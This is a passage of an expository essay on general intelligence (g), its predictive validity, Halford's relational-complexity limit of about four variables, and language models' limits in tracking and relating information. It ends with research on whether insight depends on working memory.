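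The theory's weak point, as Conway, Kovacs and others concede in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is that it did not specify which executive processes matter or how they are related. The explanations may all be partly true. Van der Maas and colleagues' 2017 paper combines them in one model, in which abilities help one another grow, some abilities are more central than others, and each test samples several at once.

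### *g* as a statistic and *g* as a cause

The 2017 paper compares two ways of understanding a factor. If several poor thermometers take readings in many places, their readings will correlate, and the factor behind them is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures but doesn't cause them. *g* is like temperature if test scores correlate because of a common cause, and more like an economic index if they correlate because of bonds, mutualism or process overlap.

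As a statistic, *g* is reliable. Krakauer cites work in which general factors from independently designed batteries correlated at more than 0.95. This doesn't establish a cause, since two broad price indices would also rise and fall together. Kovacs and Conway make the same point with an imaginary test-taker, John. If he is better than most people at vocabulary, he is probably better than most at mental rotation too, but it doesn't follow that he used the same ability for both.

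They go on to argue that John probably didn't use one ability for both tests. Damage to different parts of the brain can impair verbal ability and spare spatial ability, or the reverse. Scores have also risen unevenly between generations, by as much as 15 points a generation on some reasoning tests but by only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and arithmetic. Defenders of a common cause can reply that these changes affect specific abilities and not *g*. That reply is harder to accept for brain damage than for generational change. If John relies on one ability for both tests, damage to it should lower both scores, so damage that lowers only one must have affected something else. Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, avoided part of the problem by treating *g* as a property, such as speed, that affects all mental processes, rather than as a mental process itself.

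Studies of twins and other relatives can also test the two views. If *g* is a cause, genes and upbringing should influence different tests mainly through *g*, whereas if it is an index, they should influence the tests directly. *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective* (2025) compared models of this kind in four large samples and found support for both views.

### What *g* predicts

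An index can be useful for prediction whatever lies behind it. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 240 samples with more than 105,000 pupils, Bettina Roth and colleagues estimated the correlation between intelligence and school grades at 0.54. In 2007, Ian Deary and colleagues studied more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between *g* at age 11 and overall performance in national exams at 16. The second figure is higher partly because it relates two factors, which contain less measurement error than ordinary scores, and partly because exams are more uniform than teachers' grades. Neither figure shows that ability alone drives achievement. *Cross-Lagged Relationships Between Cognitive Ability and Math Achievement* notes that researchers traditionally assumed this, but mutualism implies that learning mathematics could also improve general ability.

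For years, the best-known estimate of the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. That estimate depends heavily on a statistical correction. If an employer hires only applicants with high scores, the employees' scores vary little, and the correlation among them will understate the correlation among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust it upwards. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had adjusted too much, because many of the studies had tested existing employees who had not been selected on anything close to the test. They revised the estimate to 0.31. A later review by Sackett and others, covering studies from this century, found a correlation of 0.22, or 0.16 before corrections.

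A correlation of 0.51 accounts for 26% of the variation in job performance, 0.31 for about 10%, and 0.22 for about 5%. In-Sue Oh and other critics reply that omitting the correction for studies of existing employees probably makes the estimates too low. The true figure may lie in between, but 0.51 is hard to defend for present-day jobs. Most of these studies also use supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and supervisors may overlook good work or favor agreeable people.

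### How uneven ordinary people are

Scores that correlate at around 0.5 can still differ widely within one person. Suppose that every pair of the WISC-V's five main index scores correlated at exactly 0.5. Half of the variance in each score would be common to all five, so it would cancel out when a child's scores were compared with one another. The rest of each score would vary independently, with a standard deviation of 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points. The highest and lowest of five independent scores are on average 2.33 standard deviations apart, so a typical child's best and worst scores would differ by about 25 points. The child in the sample report, whose scores of 111 and 82 are 29 points apart, is not very unusual.

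Psychologists disagree about whether the full-scale IQ is still valid in such cases. In an influential guide to the previous edition, Dawn Flanagan and Alan Kaufman advised against interpreting it if the highest and lowest of the four index scores differed by 23 points or more. They reasoned that an average of very different scores does not describe a single ability. Again assuming correlations of 0.5, roughly four children in ten would have a gap that large.

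In 2007 Marley Watkins and colleagues compared children with and without significant scatter in their scores, and found that full-scale IQ predicted reading and mathematics about equally well in both groups. In the same year, Catherine Fiorello, James Hale and colleagues argued that for children with learning disabilities, attention disorders or brain injuries, the index scores had too little in common for the overall score to mean much. Fiorello and Hale's team was partly answering a different question. A school can use the full-scale IQ to forecast a child's average marks despite the scatter, but a teacher deciding whether the same child needs help with memory or with spatial tasks has to look at the separate scores.

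### Savants and tilt

Savants are an extreme case of unevenness. They have an outstanding skill in one area, often music, drawing, mental arithmetic or naming the weekday of any date, despite serious difficulties in most others. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could communicate in at least 15 languages but scored far below average on non-verbal tests and could not look after himself. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat savants as the familiar example of capability without generality.

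Savants are too rare to have much effect on correlations in the population, so their existence is compatible with a strong positive manifold. But it refutes the idea that *g* sets a ceiling on every ability. Savants are less informative about original work, because many of their skills rest on memory, long practice and learnable patterns, such as those of the calendar.

Very able people are often uneven in a milder way. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded in the United States in 1971, gave gifted children of 12 or 13 the SAT, a university entrance exam. Because the exam was meant for 17-year-olds, it was hard enough to separate children who would all have come near the top of an ordinary school test. In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 of them more than 25 years later. They measured each child's level by adding the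 mathematical and verbal scores, and the child's "tilt" by taking the difference between them. A child who scored 650 in mathematics and 450 in verbal has the same level as a child with the reverse scores, but the opposite tilt.

Level helped to predict whether participants produced notable creative work, while tilt helped to predict the field. Those who leaned towards mathematics were more likely to earn patents or get posts in science and engineering, and those who leaned towards verbal ability were more likely to publish novels or get posts in the humanities. Tilt may reflect interests as well as ability, since children practise what they enjoy. Children could qualify for the study on either score, so it probably included more people with a strong tilt than a sample chosen by total score would have.

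### Is *g* weaker among the able?

Spearman suspected that abilities correlate less strongly among able people, a claim now known as his law of diminishing returns. It means that *g* explains less of the variation among them, so one of their scores predicts the others less well. It doesn't mean that able people have less general ability.

Kovacs and Conway cite several studies in which different tests correlated more strongly in less able groups. They add that in countries with higher average scores, *g* explains less of the differences between people, and that the average correlation between tests has fallen as scores have risen over the generations. Process overlap predicts all of this, because executive failures lower performance on every kind of test, so scores depend more on specific abilities where such failures are rare. An extension of mutualism to schoolwork predicts the opposite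 pattern for the correlation between ability and achievement. According to *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*, it implies that abler pupils gain more from educational resources, which should strengthen the link between their ability and their achievement.

Test design and statistical methods can produce apparent diminishing returns where none exist. If a test has too few hard questions, able people bunch near the top and their scores correlate less with everything else. Aja Murray and colleagues showed in 2013 that skewed scores of this kind could create the appearance of Spearman's law. Researchers who split people into groups by IQ can also distort their results, because selecting people by their total score changes the correlations between its parts. Elliot Tucker-Drob avoided splitting his sample in a 2009 analysis of 6,273 Americans aged 4 to 101, and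 still found weaker links between abilities at higher levels of *g*. The law is therefore probably more than an artefact, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues rarely found diminishing returns when they used a different measure of generality.

The effect of age is separate from the effect of ability. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025) followed 17,979 American children tested in mathematics, reading, science, working memory and cognitive flexibility. Over time, the tests' loadings on the general factor (*g*) stayed about the same, while most of the loadings on subject-specific factors rose. The children's abilities became more specialised without *g* weakening, which fits the researchers' view that children develop particular abilities by putting effort into particular subjects.

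## How many variables people and machines can relate at once

Working memory is one possible common cause of people's test scores, and it clearly limits how much they can think about at once. But the best-known tests of it count how many items someone can repeat back. That is a poor guide to how many they can relate at once, because remembering seven numbers is much easier than working out how seven quantities affect one another.

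### Relational complexity

*Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity* (Halford, Wilson and Phillips, 1998) uses mental arithmetic to illustrate the difference between storing information and processing it. Someone adding 79 and 86 first adds 9 and 6 to get 15, then keeps the 5 in memory while adding the tens. They don't use the 5 in that next step, whereas they had to use the 9 and the 6 together to get 15.

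They therefore measure capacity by relational complexity, which is the number of interacting variables that a person must represent together in the hardest single step of a task. Someone who chooses a restaurant by how much money they have relates two variables, money and restaurant. If the importance of the occasion also affects the choice, but mainly when they have plenty of money, they must relate three. If hunger also makes them extravagant, unless they are very poor, they must relate four.

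A task's length doesn't determine its complexity by this measure. Counting the peas in a box takes hundreds of steps but is simple, because each step involves only the running total and the next pea. Understanding the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" is a short task but a very demanding one. The man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept, but a reader can't work out who did any one of these things without also working out who did the others.

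Halford and colleagues define a task's complexity by the least demanding strategy available to humans, so it drops if someone finds a way to split the problem. For example, if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? Most people find this maddening when they take it all in at once, but it becomes easy once they see that five days after the day before yesterday is three days from now, so today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. The definition is awkward to apply, because a psychologist who assigns a task a complexity of five has to be confident that no easier strategy exists.

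Halford and colleagues concluded from earlier experiments that adults can process about one four-variable relation at a time, such as the proportion *a*/*b* = *c*/*d*, in which each term depends on the other three. They call the limit soft and apply it only to deliberate thought. The visual system relates far more than four things at once, but people cannot redirect that capacity to tasks such as calculating their taxes.

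### The four-variable limit

A direct test needs a problem that people can't split into smaller parts. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others, so all the variables must be considered together. For example, a drug might lower blood pressure by 10 points in older women and 2 points in younger women, a difference of 8. In men it might lower blood pressure by 3 points at any age, a difference of zero. The gap between 8 and zero is a three-way interaction of drug, age and sex. If that gap depends on a fourth variable, such as diet, there is a four-way interaction. If diet's effect on the gap depends on a fifth variable, there is a five-way interaction.

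The participants were 30 academics who were used to interpreting this kind of data. According to the press account *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), each problem paired graphs with an incomplete verbal description of how two to five fictitious variables interacted. Participants had to complete the sentences to match the graphs. The researchers timed them and asked how confident they were in each solution.

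The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that academics were significantly slower, less accurate and less confident with four-way interactions than with three-way ones. One said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". On five-way interactions, the academics did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that people can relate about four variables at most at once.

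Since these participants had more relevant practice than most people, the general public would probably do no better. But the experiment used only one kind of problem, and adding variables also gave participants more to look at. If each variable has two values, a three-way interaction takes 8 bars to display and a five-way interaction takes 32, so some participants may simply have lost their place.

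The number four also depends partly on how variables are counted. The 1998 paper includes the outcome in its count, so a four-way interaction with blood pressure as the outcome would count as five variables. The sharp decline over so small a range is more informative than the exact number.

### Chunking

People solve problems with more than four variables in two ways. One is to break the problem into parts and take them in turn, as in the puzzle about Friday. The other is chunking, or treating several things as one. In the press account's example, an experienced baker thinks of creaming the butter, sugar and egg together as a single step. A driver treats speed as one quantity, although it is a relation between distance and time.

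Chunking makes the limit hard to see in experts. An engineer who seems to weigh thirty quantities at once may be relating three or four chunks, each built up over years. Halford's team used fictitious variables so that participants would have no existing chunks to use.

Chunking makes the relations inside a chunk hard to access. The baker can't tell from her single step what would happen with half the sugar. To find out, she has to unpack the step and fit the ingredients into the same few places. A good chunk leaves out only what doesn't matter for the problem, so people with the same simultaneous capacity but different chunks can differ greatly in the hardest problems they can solve. Finding such a chunk for the first time can be an insight.

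### Working memory and reasoning

People who do well on tests of working memory also tend to do well on tests of fluid reasoning. In 2005 Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway re-analysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72 between the two abilities, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. In a meta-analysis published the same year, Phillip Ackerman and colleagues estimated the correlation between working memory and general intelligence at only 0.48. The estimate for Schmiedek's participants before their hundred days of practice was higher than both.

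People with a larger working memory tend to reason better, perhaps because they can keep more of a problem in mind. Halford and colleagues point out that most tests of working memory require both storing items and processing them. The correlation therefore can't show which of the two matters for reasoning, or whether either improves it.

Training experiments have tested whether practising memory tasks improves reasoning. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had people practise a task in which squares appeared on a screen while a voice read out letters. They had to notice when a square's position or a letter matched the one several steps earlier. After up to 19 days of practice, they also did better on a test of fluid reasoning. The result has not held up well. In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme reviewed 87 publications on memory training. Trained people got better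 at similar memory tasks, but there was no convincing evidence that they reasoned better than control groups who had spent the time on some other activity.

People can get better at a memory task without gaining any capacity, so it goes too far to conclude that working memory has no effect on reasoning. In 1980 Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating digits for more than 230 hours. He went from 7 digits to 79, largely by chunking them as running times, but when the researchers switched to letters, he could repeat only about six. Memory training may raise scores without raising capacity, which would fit Schmiedek's finding that practice weakened the correlation between memory scores and reasoning.

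The failures rule out the idea that anything that raises memory scores will also improve reasoning. They are also some evidence against mutualism, which predicts that gains in one ability will spread to others, though a few weeks of training may be too short for this to happen. Capacity may still affect reasoning but be hard to enlarge, or both may depend on something else, such as control of attention, that the training did not change. Telling these explanations apart would require a method that reliably enlarges capacity.

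### Context length

A language model's context length is the amount of text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Context length is not necessarily a measure of the model's working memory. If it were, a model that can take in several novels would be far better than a person at relating things.

The closest equivalent to one step of human thought is the calculation that produces one token of output. The input passes through the model's layers, and a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. All of the text is available during this calculation, but the model may not be able to combine all of it at once. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, it runs a new calculation for each token and can use what it has already written.

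On some simple tasks, models can keep track of more things at once than people can. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) had 48 people read short stories in which characters moved objects around, then asked where one of the objects had ended up. People typed the right location 87% of the time when there was a single object that stayed in one place, but 65% of the time when three objects moved among three places. This decline did not depend on how recently the story had mentioned the object. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, two models with about 70 billion parameters each, were still close to perfect with four objects.

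People had only 40 seconds to read each story and might have done better with more time. The question was also about only one object. A reader who didn't know which one had to keep track of them all, but never had to relate one object's position to another's. The result therefore shows that models are better than people at keeping several facts up to date, at least over a short story.

### Old and updated values

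Models can lose track of even the latest value of a variable when inputs are longer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of words in up to 46 categories, such as tools or landforms. Each new word replaced the previous one in its category. At the end, the model had to give the latest word for each category. The task required no inference, and the instructions made clear that only that word counted.

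Each doubling of the number of updates lowered accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points, and many models ended up with accuracy near zero. At first, their wrong answers were mostly words that had been correct earlier, a problem psychologists call proactive interference. Under heavier loads, the models increasingly gave words that had never appeared.

More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran another version that kept the stream fixed and varied only how many categories the model had to report. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, was almost perfect with two categories and got less than 5% right with 46. Across 30 openly available models, larger ones resisted interference better, while context length made no detectable difference.

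Telling the models to forget earlier values hardly helped. The researchers got better results by inserting a made-up question and answer partway through, as though the first part of the task were already over. With this insertion, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well after 150 updates as it had done after 30 to 45 without it. The old values had evidently been competing with the new ones, and the insertion reduced their influence.

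Wang and Sun compare this to human working memory, because people with less of it also suffer more from interference. They cite experiments in which people's recall stopped getting worse after a certain amount of interference, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. The comparison is loose, since nobody could keep 46 changing words in mind, and those experiments presumably used far fewer. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it tested, old values disrupted memory for new ones more than new values disrupted memory for old ones. People usually show the opposite pattern.

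Wang and Sun finished testing in May 2025, so their scores are out of date. But a more recent experiment also found a large gap between how much models can take in and how much they can keep track of. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items, such as a row of the letter *a* separated by commas. The median model could count reliably up to only 50, 0.045% of the way through its context window. The best model reached 627. Over the release years they compared, context windows grew about 80-fold, while the median count grew 1.6-fold.

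In Halford's terms, counting identical letters is as simple as counting peas. The models failed to keep a total that the text never states, which is a more basic task than relating several variables, so these failures don't show that models can relate only a few.

### Pairs, triples and whole inputs

*Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of which problems are hard for a model that answers without written reasoning. If the input is cut in two at any point, information from the first part can reach the second only through a short summary, which can't depend on what comes after the cut, and through looking back at individual tokens. The theory limits the number of bits in the summary and the number of tokens the model can look back at. A problem counts as easy if some fixed limits are enough for inputs of any length, and as hard if the limits have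 to grow with the input.

The theory puts a sharp boundary between pairs and triples. Suppose a list of 200 numbers ends in 30. To find a pair that includes the 30 and adds up to 100, a model only has to look back for a 70. To find a triple, it needs two other numbers that add up to 70. A 45 is useful only if there is also a 25, so the model can't rule any number in or out by itself and has 19,701 pairs of other numbers to consider. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a version of the pair problem requires looking back at only one token, while for the corresponding triple problem at least one of the two limits has to keep growing as the list gets longer.

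Some of their hard problems involve much less interaction. Deciding whether most entries in a list are "yes" requires only a count, which fits into eight bits for 200 entries. The problem is still hard in their sense because the count needs more bits as the list grows. The theory therefore measures how much information must cross the cut, which can be large even when a person could do the task one simple step at a time.

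The researchers tested versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 100 examples of each problem at each length. The models mostly did well on the easy problems at every length, but none did better than guessing on the hard ones with 200 items. More realistic tasks gave similar results. Models could usually find one negative hotel review among many positive ones, but struggled to decide whether most reviews in a collection were positive. They also had trouble with variable tracking, in which a program copies values from one variable to the next and the model must work out the last variable's value.

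A newer benchmark is meant to measure relational complexity in Halford's sense. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all since superseded, on puzzles in mathematics, biology and chemistry. In the mathematical puzzles, the models had to fill a gap in a grid of numbers by choosing from eight answers. When the rule involved one or two variables, they were nearly perfect, and still scored 91% on grids of 30 by 30. When each number was the remainder after dividing the sum of its six neighbours by seven, they averaged about 12%, which is what guessing would give. Larger grids didn't help. Letting the models write more reasoning, up to 16,384 tokens, usually added only two or three percentage points on the mathematical puzzles where the researchers tried it.

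This puzzle probably does not have a complexity of six. Anyone who knows the rule can add up the neighbours one at a time, remembering only a running total. The benchmark rates one of its chemistry tasks at two for the same reason, since the model can check molecules one at a time. The hard part of the number puzzle is probably discovering the rule, because a solver who looks at a number and two or three of its neighbours will see no pattern. This may well get harder with every variable in the rule, but it is a different difficulty from relating six known quantities.

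### Written reasoning as a notebook

Models can get around many of these limits by writing out their reasoning. Schnabel and colleagues prove that two bits of summary and three tokens of looking back are then enough for any problem a computer can solve. The model writes out the state of a simple computer after every step, so each new step depends on very little. The number of steps may be impractically large.

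In their experiments, 250 words of reasoning helped only modestly. OpenAI's o3, which had no length limit, did extremely well on the hard problems, though it sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the leading models had largely saturated RULER, a set of long-text tests that includes variable tracking.

Questions about a whole collection of texts have stayed difficult for longer. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) asked models which category was most common among a large number of short texts, or how the mix changed after a certain date. The models could easily classify each text separately, but most scored below 50% when the input reached 128,000 tokens. They had trouble finding the relevant texts and combining the results. Some ran out of space because they tried to write out a label for every text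 before answering.

Dividing up the work helps here too. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested GPT-5 on a set of Oolong questions with inputs of up to 4 million tokens. The model scored 59% when it received everything at once and 81% with software that let it pass parts of the job to other agents. People gain in a similar way when they break up a problem that has too many variables to consider together. The model can solve harder problems this way, although the amount it can consider at once hasn't changed.

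Written reasoning helps models with some tasks more than others. Dai and Fan compared models with it turned on and off. Reasoning let 12 of 13 models track objects through longer series of swaps, with a median improvement of 4.6 times. For counting identical letters, the median change across 77 models was zero, although reasoning typically used more than 200 times as many tokens. A note such as "the cup is now on the left" is easy to connect to a particular swap. But "37 so far" is little use if every letter looks the same and the model can't find the thirty-seventh again, whereas a person with a pencil could cross out each letter while counting.

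### Chollet's near-optimal human

A large working memory may be less of an advantage than it seems, because notes can make up for so much. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, made this argument in a post that Towell quotes and criticises in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet regards intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into models that work in new situations. He thinks this efficiency has an upper limit and that people are already close to it, so further progress is like making a ball rounder, which at some point hardly matters. Machines will have faster processing, perfect recall and far more working memory, but in his view these are "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools".

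A learner that can relate only a few variables at once may not be at much of a disadvantage. Four variables with two values each can combine in 16 ways, ten in 1,024, and twenty in more than a million. A learner with a few hundred examples would never see most of the combinations of twenty variables, so the ability to consider all twenty together would often be wasted. A mind limited to four variables will also miss little if most of the world's regularities involve only a few at a time.

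Halford's experiment is evidence against Chollet's claim that human intelligence is near-optimal. The academics had all the data in front of them but did no better than chance on a five-way interaction, which an ideal reasoner would have handled easily. Chollet could reply that five-way interactions rarely matter, or that a statistician with a pencil could work one out in a few minutes. But either reply would limit the claim to the problems people usually meet and the tools they usually have.

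Towell broadens this point with the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Human intelligence could then be near-optimal only for some problems, such as those our ancestors faced. The theorem supports this less than it seems to, because nearly all of the problems it averages over have no pattern to learn, but it does show that a claim of optimality has to specify which problems it covers.

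Towell mainly objects that a notebook stores variables without relating them. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any of them, but still has to think about them a few at a time, and would therefore miss a pattern that exists only in all 500 together. Towell puts the limit at about seven, the traditional estimate of how many items people can remember at once, though Halford's four would suit the argument better.

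Such patterns do exist, but a person with a notebook can sometimes find them. Suppose 500 switches always have an even number turned on and are otherwise random. Any 499 of them look random, so this is the kind of pattern Towell describes. Yet a child could check it by going down the row and keeping track of whether the number turned on so far is odd or even. If the rule applied only to some unknown subset of the switches, there would be about 10¹⁵⁰ subsets to try. Even then, someone who thought of writing each example as an equation could find the subset by solving a few hundred equations on paper, though it would be tedious.

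A mind that relates a few things at a time can therefore find patterns among hundreds, contrary to Towell's claim, if it has the right representation and enough time. When it has no good representation, or the task takes billions of steps, a notebook is not a realistic substitute for relating more things at once.

### Protein structure

Towell's main example is predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape. Two amino acids far apart on the chain may end up touching, depending on how the rest of it folds. Researchers tried for about half a century to predict the shape from the sequence. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so for many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods. In Towell's view it succeeded by modeling the interactions of thousands of amino acids at once, which no person could do.

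The way AlphaFold 2 works only partly supports this. As John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind explained in 2021, the network keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and revises it repeatedly. In one of the main steps, it updates the entry for amino acids A and B by going through every possible third amino acid, C. It combines the entry for A and C with the entry for B and C, then adds up the results for every C. The reasoning is roughly that if A and B are both close to C, they can't be far from each other. Each term in the sum involves three amino acids, fewer than the four variables in Halford's limit, and computing the sum requires only a running total.

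But no one could do this by hand. A chain of 300 amino acids has 44,850 pairs, each with 298 possible third members, which makes more than 13 million terms. At one term a second, a single round would take five months of nonstop work, and the network has 48 rounds. Each term also consists of many numbers. Before any of this, DeepMind had to find the right settings for the network by training it on well over 100,000 structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory.

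So Towell is wrong to suppose that protein folding required a mind that can relate thousands of variables in one indivisible step. But a notebook would not have been enough. Chollet could count AlphaFold as an external tool, since biologists now use it routinely, but then his claim would hold for any machine that people can operate, however far its abilities exceeded theirs.

People also supplied much of the representation. By the 1990s, biologists had realised that when two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. Comparing related proteins from many species can therefore reveal which pairs are likely to be close together, and AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on such comparisons. Biologists had reduced an interaction among hundreds of amino acids to clues about pairs, and the network could combine far more of those clues than the biologists could.

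## Whether insight and creativity depend on mental capacity

People can relate only about four variables at once, but they can still solve much larger problems if they find a good way to represent them. Psychologists disagree about whether finding a good representation depends on the same mental capacity as ordinary reasoning.

According to the "business as usual" theory, insight depends on working memory, like other deliberate thinking. The solver has to hold the parts of a problem in mind, break up a faulty representation and try new arrangements, so people with more capacity should have more insights. In the "special process" theory, new representations come mainly from associations that spread through long-term memory without much conscious control. A strong working memory could then hinder insight, because it helps people concentrate on what seems relevant, and insight problems are designed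 to make the wrong things seem relevant.

### The nine dots

In a classic insight problem, people must draw four straight lines through nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, without lifting the pen. Most people begin with lines that turn only on dots, which makes the problem impossible. The first line can cover at most three dots and each later line at most two new ones, for a total of nine, so all four lines must cover three dots each and join end to end. Only the sides and diagonals of the square can do this. Covering the middle dot of every side takes all four sides, which leaves no line for the centre dot.

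The solution is to turn outside the square. The first line starts at the top left dot, runs along the top row and ends one space past the last dot. The second runs diagonally back through the right-hand dot of the middle row and the middle dot of the bottom row, and ends one space below the bottom left dot. The third goes straight up the left-hand column to the start, and the fourth goes diagonally down through the centre to the bottom right dot.

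*The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators* (DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth, 2017) divides insight problem-solving into three phases. People first represent the problem, usually wrongly. They then try solutions that fit this representation until they get stuck, and finally they restructure the representation. In the nine-dot problem, restructuring means realising that a line can turn where there is no dot.

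This realisation isn't always enough. In 1981 Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba told people that they would have to draw outside the square, and most still failed. They had many more possible lines to consider and had to picture several at once. *How Working Memory Provides Representational Change During Insight Problem Solving* (Korovkin, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2018) cites a finding that success on the nine dots is associated with spatial but not verbal working memory. This fits the business-as-usual theory, but people may need spatial working memory only to picture the lines, not to think of leaving the square.

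### Evidence for a shared workspace

A broader test needs many problems and many measures of working memory. In *Much Ado About Aha!*, Chuderski and Jastrzębski (2018) gave 318 adults four tests of fluid reasoning, 13 working memory tasks and 40 insight problems. The memory tasks covered storage, recall, updating, combining items and controlling attention. The insight problems included verbal, spatial and mathematical puzzles.

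Working memory accounted for 51.8% of the variance in insight problem solving, a correlation of about 0.72, which matches the median that Kane and colleagues found for working memory and fluid reasoning. Insight problem solving and reasoning shared 84.6% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.92, so in this sample they were almost the same ability. The link with working memory was as strong among very able people as among others, and it was the same whether or not people reported a feeling of insight when they solved a problem.

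Chuderski and Jastrzębski conclude that there is little special about insight beyond working memory. Their figures don't quite support that conclusion, though they are strong evidence against the idea that capacity generally hinders insight. If working memory correlates with insight problems at 0.72, it can explain a correlation of at most 0.72 between those problems and anything else. Insight problems correlate more strongly than that with reasoning, so something besides working memory must help to link the two.

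A smaller study supports the same conclusion. In *Insightful Imagery is Related to Working Memory Updating*, Nęcka, Żak and Gruszka (2016) gave 89 young men 31 insight problems and a memory task. In the memory task, the men watched a stream of numbers and pressed a key when one matched the number two or four places earlier. Performance on this task shared up to 30% of its variance with success on the insight problems, even after the researchers controlled for general ability.

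### When more capacity hurts

Some experiments have found that people with more working memory do worse. One used the water-jug task, in which people measure out an amount of water using three jugs. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres, for example, you can get 100 litres by filling the largest, pouring off 21 litres and then pouring off 3 litres twice. After several problems that need the same method, you get jugs of 23, 49 and 3 litres and have to measure out 20. The method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much easier to fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3. In 2007 Sian Beilock and Marci DeCaro found that people with more working memory were more likely to persist with the long method. They still got the right answer, so this shows only that more working memory can make people slower to look for a better method.

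Knowledge can have a similar effect. In 1998 Jennifer Wiley asked people to find one word that goes with each of "plate", "broken" and "shot". The answer is "glass", but baseball experts tended to get stuck on "home". In a later study, the experts with the most working memory were the least likely to give up such wrong answers.

In 2016, DeCaro and colleagues reported more direct evidence against the business-as-usual theory. In their first experiment, people had to correct false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks by moving a single stick. For example, they could correct III + III = III by moving one stick of the plus sign to make it an equals sign, which gives III = III = III. People with more working memory solved fewer of the problems that required insight. In the second experiment, which used word puzzles, this negative relation appeared only after the researchers controlled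 for how well people solved ordinary problems.

Such an adjustment can turn a positive relation negative. Suppose memory correlates at 0.3 with insight problems and at 0.5 with ordinary problems, and the two kinds of problem correlate at 0.7. Among people who are equally good at ordinary problems, the correlation between memory and insight is (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.7²)), or about −0.08. DeCaro's team could reply that this is the right comparison, because it removes the benefit that memory brings to all problems. But if two people are equally good at ordinary problems, the one with more memory must be weaker in some other way, such as effort or knowledge, and that weakness could also hurt their performance on insight problems.

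In 2017 Chuderski and Jastrzębski tried to replicate the matchstick result, ran two further experiments, and found that people with more working memory did better. DeCaro and colleagues replied that other conditions can change the strength or direction of this relation. In their view, capacity helps when a problem is complicated to understand or has many possible solutions to test. It makes little difference when a problem is simple or people can solve it by association, and it hurts when it leads people to use complex methods where a simple one would work.

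DeCaro's team also pointed out differences between the experiments. Chuderski and Jastrzębski had not excluded people who already knew the puzzles, had mixed different kinds of insight problem in one session, and had encouraged flexible thinking in some experiments. People with more working memory may be better at acting on such cues. The suggestion that the Polish participants were more flexible because more of them were bilingual is weaker, since DeCaro's team did not know which languages people in either sample spoke.

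The reply makes the contradictory results easier to understand, but a theory with this many moderators can explain almost any result. The theory would be more convincing if researchers predicted which change would reverse the correlation and then reversed it. The 2018 study doesn't settle the matter, because people who attempt 40 puzzles of different kinds will probably learn to expect a trick.

An earlier experiment, by Ivan Ash and Jennifer Wiley in 2006, tested one part of DeCaro's account. It used two versions of a set of insight problems, one with many possible moves before people got stuck and one with only a few. Working memory predicted success only on the version with many moves. This suggests that the restructuring itself takes little capacity, but not that greater capacity makes it harder.

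Other experiments changed people's control of attention instead of comparing people who already differed. In 2012 Andrew Jarosz, Gregory Colflesh and Jennifer Wiley gave people enough alcohol to bring their blood alcohol level to about 0.075%. Their working memory got worse, but they did better on word problems like the one about "plate", "broken" and "shot". In 2005 Carlo Reverberi and colleagues found that patients with damage to the side of the frontal lobe were about twice as likely as healthy people to solve III + III = III. Giving people an extra task that occupies working memory also tends to disrupt step-by-step solutions more than sudden ones.

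These results are hard to explain if insight is just ordinary reasoning. But alcohol also changes mood and inhibition, and frontal damage can affect much more than working memory. The results therefore support the narrower claim that too much control of attention can keep people stuck on a wrong approach, and that loosening that control sometimes helps.

### Unreliable insight problems

The disagreement is partly about measurement. Nęcka and colleagues note that some studies of insight used ten problems or fewer, and one used a single problem. A single insight problem is a very noisy measure, since someone may solve it by luck or because they have seen it before.

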